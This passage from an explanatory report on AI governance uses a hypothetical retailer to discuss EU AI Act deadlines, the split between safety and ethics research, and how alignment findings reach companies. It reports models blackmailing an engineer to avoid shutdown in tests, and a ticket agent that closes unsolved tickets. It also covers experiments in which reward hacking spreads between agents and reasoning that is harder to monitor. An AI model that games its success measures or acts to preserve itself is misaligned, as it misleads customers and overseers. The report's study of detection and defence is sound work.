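One participant said after the workshop that governance seemed "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money. The workshop seems to have improved attitudes, at least for a while, but it offers little evidence that the law changed the product, because the team had wanted the monitoring system anyway and the notices already existed.

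Letting a team judge which rules matter also poses a problem, because risk management can look useless to a developer who doesn't work with the people it protects. At the retailer, shop managers would probably welcome a rule requiring explanations of the tool's ranking and dislike one requiring them to record why they rejected people. Rejected applicants might need the second rule more. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos accept that outside checks need evidence, and suggest explaining to staff how each rule improves the system or protects users.

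The start-up is a provider, and its employees could change the software themselves. An ordinary company could still use the method by asking recruiters and shop managers how they would meet the duty to oversee the hiring tool. They might point out that nobody can read 90 applications on a Saturday, a problem that a lawyer drafting the procedure alone could easily miss.

### Arguing for money when a law is late

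Laws also affect the work before they apply. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cite current and expected regulation to get money and staff. Citing regulation lets them present the work as a condition of doing business, which managers find harder to refuse than an appeal to ethics. Companies wrote policies, created jobs and set up reviews because they expected the EU AI Act, long before anyone could enforce its main duties. This supports Bamberger and Mulligan's view that legal pressure can build expertise, although some companies may have set up committees without gaining any.

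An argument for funding that relies on a legal deadline gets weaker when the deadline is postponed. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed predate the EU's postponement, so they do not measure its effect on budgets. Clancy reports that EU banks welcomed the delay, but a bank might use the extra time to test its models properly or spend the money on something else.

Suppose the retailer's governance lead secured $40,000 for an outside test of the hiring tool by citing the August 2026 deadline, and the finance director now suggests waiting until autumn 2027. The governance lead can reply that discrimination and data protection laws already apply to the tool, and that the retailer needs months of hiring results to judge whether it ranks candidates well. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also states that the amendment does not suspend duties that already apply. Law firms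 earn money from companies that prepare early, but the text of the amendment supports Steptoe on this point.

She should be careful not to exaggerate the new deadline's effect. A high-risk system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The hiring tool might therefore be exempt for a time, though its vendor has already replaced the underlying model once and may well do so again.

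The finance director may also doubt that the new date will hold. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the July changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. A company that agrees might wait for another amendment. In Colorado, waiting would have saved a company the cost of preparing for impact assessments that the state no longer requires. The start-up in Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos' study faced a similar choice. The EU had not yet provided the simplified documentation form it had promised small companies, so any work the start-up did might prove unnecessary.

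A budget for testing is safer if the test also serves something the company wants now. If the test might show that the tool rejects good sales assistants, the head of recruitment has a reason to help pay for it, whatever EU lawmakers decide. That argument is weaker when the harm costs the company nothing, as when a time limit shuts out a few applicants who use screen readers. In that case, the governance lead needs a law that already applies and some prospect that a regulator or an applicant will use it.

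## What reaches companies from alignment research

If the developers of the retailer's hiring tool trained it on past managers' biased ratings, it would score well on its own test while ranking good sales assistants too low. A responsible AI practitioner would probably call this bias. Alignment researchers call it a misspecified goal, because the measure used to train the system differs from what people wanted.

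The two fields have several such problems in common.

| Shared problem | At the retailer | In alignment research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misspecified goals | A hiring tool copies past managers' preferences | A model passes a test without doing the task |
| Evaluation | Staff try a chatbot on 200 refund questions | Researchers put a model in invented situations where it could misbehave |
| Oversight | A recruiter checks the tool's ranking | Researchers look for ways to supervise work that people cannot easily check |
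| Explanation | An analyst estimates what raised an applicant's score | Researchers trace a model's behaviour to activity inside it |

Alignment researchers can usually change the model itself, which the retailer's governance lead cannot. She starts with harms such as an applicant being turned down for a job or a shopper being denied a refund, whereas much alignment research began with the fear that people would lose control of far more capable systems. She answers to the retailer's executives and regulators, while the researcher usually answers to a laboratory's managers and to other researchers.

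These differences can lead to opposite judgments of the same system. If the retailer tells its chatbot to make refunds hard to claim, a chatbot that does so is doing what its operator intended, but customers would have good reason to call it irresponsible. Alignment researchers do discuss whose intentions a model should serve, but a practitioner faces that question every time a department's interests conflict with the public's.

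### How far the two research communities work together

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) gives the most detailed measurement of the divide. Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. "Safety" here includes alignment research, and "ethics" includes most academic work on responsible AI. They then looked at who wrote papers with whom, leaving out authors with only one paper in the set.

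Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-author ties joined two people in the same camp. If two groups of roughly equal size mixed at random, the figure would be about half. They also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, that figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration arises because a few people write many papers with many colleagues.

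The 83.1% may also make the fields look more separate than they are. About half of the authors in the network (51%) had papers matching terms from both fields. The paper's separate figures, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, combine to exactly 83.1% if every author belongs to only one field. The calculation therefore seems either to have left out the 51%, which would exaggerate the separation, or to have assigned each of them to one field.

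*Whose Safety?* (2026) later reclassified 4,317 of the same papers. Its labels matched 81.1% of the ethics labels, but it put only 27.3% of the "safety" papers in its own safety class. Most of the others went into reliability, which covers topics such as robustness and uncertainty, or into general machine learning. Neither definition is wrong, but Roytburg and Miller deliberately chose a broad one, so part of the gap they measured is probably between ethics researchers and engineers who study robustness, rather than people who worry about misaligned models.

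Neither paper measures what practitioners know. Roytburg and Miller point out that co-authorship misses other ways ideas spread, such as reading. A bank's compliance officer who has never written a paper does not appear in their network, whether or not she reads the safety reports that the bank's AI provider publishes.

### Findings that providers train into their models

Alignment research can reach the retailer in two ways. A provider can use a finding when it trains a model, which benefits the retailer even if no one there has heard of the research. Or the finding can reach the retailer's staff, who then have to act on it.

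*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a detailed example of the first route. Earlier tests had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training was largely to blame, because it consisted almost entirely of chat and hardly covered what to do when the model could use tools and act by itself.

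The researchers first trained an older model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar dilemma and behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the system also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. They then matched that result with one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model to advise *users* who faced ethical dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

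Anthropic has used these methods in every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, so a retailer that rents one gets the improvement without doing anything. A provider's rules for its models can reach customers in the same way. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models on documents about such rules before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which rules they had read about first. A company that chooses between two providers is therefore also choosing between their rules, possibly without having read them.

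### Why a provider's tests may not settle the matter

The same research gives deployers a reason to be cautious about relying on a single test score. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on cases that closely resembled the test, its score on the test improved but its results on separate audits did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly in this way, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

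Kutasov and colleagues also state that their tests cover a limited set of situations. They do not claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure used to grade it without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that its alignment evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

By December 2026 the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sounded less optimistic than Kutasov and colleagues had in May. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because some methods can carry over to new situations better than others, as Kutasov and colleagues found, even if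 most do not carry over well.

Suppose the retailer's chatbot has answered questions about returns for a year without trouble, and the customer-service director wants to let it issue refunds and cancel orders. A year of good answers is weak evidence about how it will act with those powers, because Claude 4 also behaved well in chat before it failed the tests with tools. The governance lead should treat the change as a new use and send it back through review. She should not conclude that the model is likely to blackmail anyone. The dilemmas in the tests were extreme and invented, and a model's results on them don't show how well it would handle refunds.

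A developer's tests of its own model still help the practitioner choose a supplier. A model that behaves badly in those tests is a poor choice for work that requires access to customers' accounts. But the developer has not tested the model with the retailer's instructions, its discount codes, or its customers in the week before Christmas.

### Findings that staff have to use themselves

Anyone can read a provider's system cards, which often report tests that no customer could run. The cards can be very long, and a useful finding may be hard to recognise. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites section 6.6.4.10 of the system card. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

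This matters to any company that checks an AI agent by reading its explanations. An insurer might have an employee read the agent's reasoning on a sample of claims and approve those where the reasoning looks sound. With newer models, the insurer should put more weight on what the agent did, such as which documents it opened and how much it paid. To draw that conclusion, someone at the insurer has to find the tenth part of a sub-subsection, understand it, and know how the claims department checks claims. The growth in model cards that Deng and colleagues found does not show how many deployers read a provider's system card or change anything after reading it.

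Providers also publish rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents describe what the provider intends, including how a model should treat instructions from a business that conflict with its users' interests. They cannot show how often the model departs from the rules. A retailer can turn a rule into a test. If the rules require honesty with customers, staff could instruct the chatbot to avoid mentioning refunds, ask it 20 direct questions about refund rights, and count the misleading answers. Li and colleagues measured how such rules affect a model during training, but they did not study whether staff at companies that use the models apply the rules.

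The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give the companies that use them instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and how people can oversee it. For hiring tools, this duty starts in December 2027, as do the deployers' own duties, so nobody can yet have measured how well it works. The retailer's customer-service agent would not normally count as high-risk, so the duty would not cover it.

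Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation of their models' abilities and limits to companies that build the models into AI systems. The vendor of the hiring tool is entitled to this documentation from the laboratory whose language model it uses, but the retailer, as the vendor's customer, is not. If the retailer built its own agent on a rented model, it would probably be entitled to the documentation, though the provider could protect confidential business information. Providers of the most capable models must also assess large-scale risks. The European Commission's AI Office oversees that work, and the providers have no general duty to send customers the results.

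A contract can fill part of this gap if the buyer has enough bargaining power. The retailer persuaded the vendor of its hiring tool to give advance notice of changes to the model. A large laboratory would be much less likely to agree to this, since it usually offers the same terms to all but its biggest customers. The closest evidence on whether companies use alignment research is BCG's survey of checks on outside AI, which does not show whether any of the checks drew on that research.

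Findings reach companies more slowly through standards, and in more general terms. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to assess risks and keep records, but lets it decide which faults to test for. A company could be certified without considering whether its agents can score well by cheating. Counting certificates would therefore show how many companies have adopted the procedures, but not how many have learned anything about how models fail. Security guidance is often more specific. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of language model applications. The term means that a system has more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires. A security team can act on that advice without knowing any alignment research.

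Training courses could explain such findings in plain language, but the courses that Madaio and colleagues heard about mostly covered other subjects. A former laboratory researcher would bring more knowledge than any course, including a sense of which published results to trust. Few ordinary companies could afford to hire one, though, and nobody seems to track how often they do.

### What buyers and providers can see of each other

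All these routes have to cross the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. The term comes from *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023). The retailer knows the vendor of its hiring tool and perhaps the laboratory behind the vendor's language model. It probably does not know who labelled the training data or which cloud company processes the applications.

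The horizon also limits what providers know about how customers use their models. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both a model's training and its use to assess the risks reliably, which makes risk management "difficult if not impossible". They add that many providers offer customers take-it-or-leave-it contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw a service.

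Their paper is a conceptual argument based on law and how cloud services work, and they did not interview deployers. Their conclusion also seems too strong for some risks. The retailer discovered the problem with the hiring tool's time limit, and could compare groups' pass rates, without knowing anything about the model. But it could not find out this way whether the vendor had trained the model on the same questions later used to test it.

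Later work gives some support to their account. Interviews in *An Empirical Exploration of Trust Dynamics in LLM Supply Chains* (2024) suggested that companies further down the chain worried about poor performance and bias, sometimes enough to hold back adoption. Developers further up trusted those companies to use the models responsibly. Each side relied on the other for something it could not easily check. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants at a September 2025 industry meeting on software security also said it was hard to choose outside models they could trust.

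*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the information does not reach customers. Suppliers probably withhold what they know about risks for commercial reasons. They may also be unaware of risks they have created, and some risks appear only when a customer combines several companies' products. More openness from suppliers would solve only the first problem. It is unclear how common each problem is, partly because few of the actual relationships between companies in these supply chains have been documented, as *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports.

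### An agent that closes tickets

A risk that appears only in use can be ordinary. Suppose the retailer gives part of its customer service to an AI agent. Customers send 3,000 queries a week, each of which becomes a ticket. Human staff used to close 2,100 of these within two days. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds of up to $50 and close tickets. Its instructions define a closed ticket as a success, and the vendor charges the retailer for each one. In its first month, the agent closes 2,700 tickets a week within two days.

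A supervisor then calls 100 customers whose tickets the agent has closed, and 30 of them still have their problem. The agent had sent many of them a link to the returns page and closed the ticket when they did not reply within a day. If 30% of its closed tickets are unsolved, the agent solves about 1,890 problems a week. The staff had left only 5% unsolved, so they solved about 1,995.

With a sample of 100, the agent's true number of solved problems could be anywhere from about 1,630 to 2,110, so it might be slightly better than the staff or a good deal worse. Even the best case is only about 115 more solved problems, although the dashboard shows 600 more closed tickets. The agent is reward hacking, in the sense that it does well on the retailer's measure without doing what the retailer wanted.

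An ordinary fairness test comparing closure rates could make the agent look even better. If customers who are learning English give up sooner than others, the agent will close a larger share of their tickets and appear to serve them especially well.

| Step in the review | What could let the fault through | What could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake form | "Answers customers faster" | Ask which number will decide whether the agent has succeeded |
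| Impact assessment | A list of privacy risks and wrong refunds | Ask how the agent could reach that number without helping anyone |
| Specialist review | Vendor tests of answers about store policy | Give the agent problems it cannot solve and see whether it hands them to staff |
| Committee decision | A target for closed tickets | Require calls to a random sample of customers |
| Monitoring | A chart of rising closures | Track reopened tickets and repeat complaints, by customer group |

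The retailer would probably catch the fault only during monitoring, after some customers had lost out, because testers usually answer the agent's messages and so don't see what happens when a customer gives up. Reviewers could find the problem earlier by asking the question in the impact assessment row, which takes no knowledge of how models learn. A customer-service manager who has seen call-centre staff rush difficult callers off the phone to meet a target might ask it immediately, but she would have to be in the review, and someone would have to tell her how the vendor gets paid.

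### Cheating that spreads between agents

The retailer's ticket agent could reward hack even though the retailer never trained the model behind it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found reward hacking in models that nobody had retrained. The study included 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

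These results come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| The task alone | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
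| A cheat from a trial in which an AI reviewer checked the work and rejected nearly every cheat | 34% |

The case in the second row is most similar to the ticket agent. One sentence about how the system would judge the work made cheating much more common, and the retailer's instructions contain a similar sentence about closed tickets.

The other rows matter to a company that runs several agents. Suppose the retailer has separate agents for refunds, deliveries and complaints, and all three can read a shared log of tickets marked "resolved". If the refund agent starts closing unanswered tickets, the other two would see from the log that this works and that the company accepts it. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

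A review that tests each agent separately would probably miss this, since the same model cheated in 7% of cases when alone and in 94% after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid recommends testing agents while they can see other agents' graded work. For the retailer, this would mean putting a few wrongly closed tickets in the log before a test and checking whether the agent closes tickets wrongly too.

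Marking a bad ticket as wrong may not be enough either. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiment approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat copied the idea. Deleting rejected work from the record might help more, though Vaid did not test this. Early warnings helped. When one teammate had cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 after one honest agent posted a warning and 2 after two warnings. These cheats carried no label, and a warning worked much less well once the record had marked a cheat as accepted.

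Vaid therefore suggests accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. The retailer could mark tickets as "closed, not confirmed" until the customer says the problem is solved, and deny the agents access to the list of customers it phones.

These percentages are not reliable estimates for customer service, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The habit also weakened when a new agent took over. When an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, it cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation for each ticket might therefore limit the spread, as long as the new agent does not read the old log. But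 Vaid's agents were breaking an explicit rule. Closing a ticket after a day's silence may not break any rule, so an agent might do it more readily.

The models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The retailer should try the models on its own tickets before using either ranking to choose a supplier.

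### How much a deployer needs to know

The retailer's governance lead can arguably ignore nearly all of this research. Providers have the staff and access to make models behave better, and she gets the improvements when she rents a newer model. The security team can limit the damage from any remaining faults. A $50 cap on refunds works equally well against a misaligned model, a programming error and a customer who tricks the agent, and nobody has to identify the cause. Alignment research also goes out of date quickly, and she has two days a week for all her AI work.

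She may also have more urgent gaps in her knowledge, like many of the practitioners in the review by Deng and colleagues. Roytburg and Miller describe critics' "distraction argument" that attention to distant catastrophes takes money and effort away from people whom AI is harming now. The same could happen on a small scale at the retailer if she spends an afternoon reading about blackmail experiments instead of asking applicants about the hiring tool.

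The reply is that only the deployer sees how its staff and customers use a system. The retailer wrote the instruction about closed tickets, agreed to pay per closure and set up the shared log. The model's provider cannot see any of this in advance. The security team might not notice anything wrong, because the agent has permission to close tickets and never exceeds its refund limit. Cobbe and colleagues' account of the horizon supports this reply, as do the gaps Kutasov and colleagues admit in their own tests.

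The reply is convincing about responsibility but less so about knowledge. It shows that the retailer has to test its agents in its own setting, but an experienced customer-service manager could help with that without having heard of alignment research. The research adds most where common sense would mislead her. She might reasonably assume that a well-behaved chatbot will stay well-behaved when it gets new tools, that rejecting a bad example stops others from copying it, or that an agent's written explanation shows why it acted. The findings from 2026, which she could learn in an hour, cast doubt on all three assumptions.

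Deployers therefore seem to need a little alignment knowledge, which someone has to select and update for them. Whenever the retailer changes models, it could ask one person to read the relevant parts of the system card and write half a page on what staff should check differently. A small company could get a similar briefing from its vendor or a trade association. No experiment has shown that such briefings improve reviews, so the retailer should keep its own short until it sees some benefit.

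It is unclear how much practitioners already know about alignment. Deng and colleagues included "safety" and "red teaming" among their search terms, so their review should have found most studies of practitioners' alignment knowledge published by August 2025, but none of its main findings is about that subject. This suggests that researchers had not studied it much by then, though a smaller or more recent study may exist. The IAPP's 2024 survey is only indirect evidence, because respondents who complained of a poor understanding of AI could have meant anything from basic statistics to how agents behave.

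A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could give 100 practitioners from banks, shops and hospitals a description of the ticket agent, including how the vendor gets paid, and ask what they would check before approving it. They could then count how many ask what happens to customers who stop replying, and compare those who had read a page about reward hacking with those who had not.
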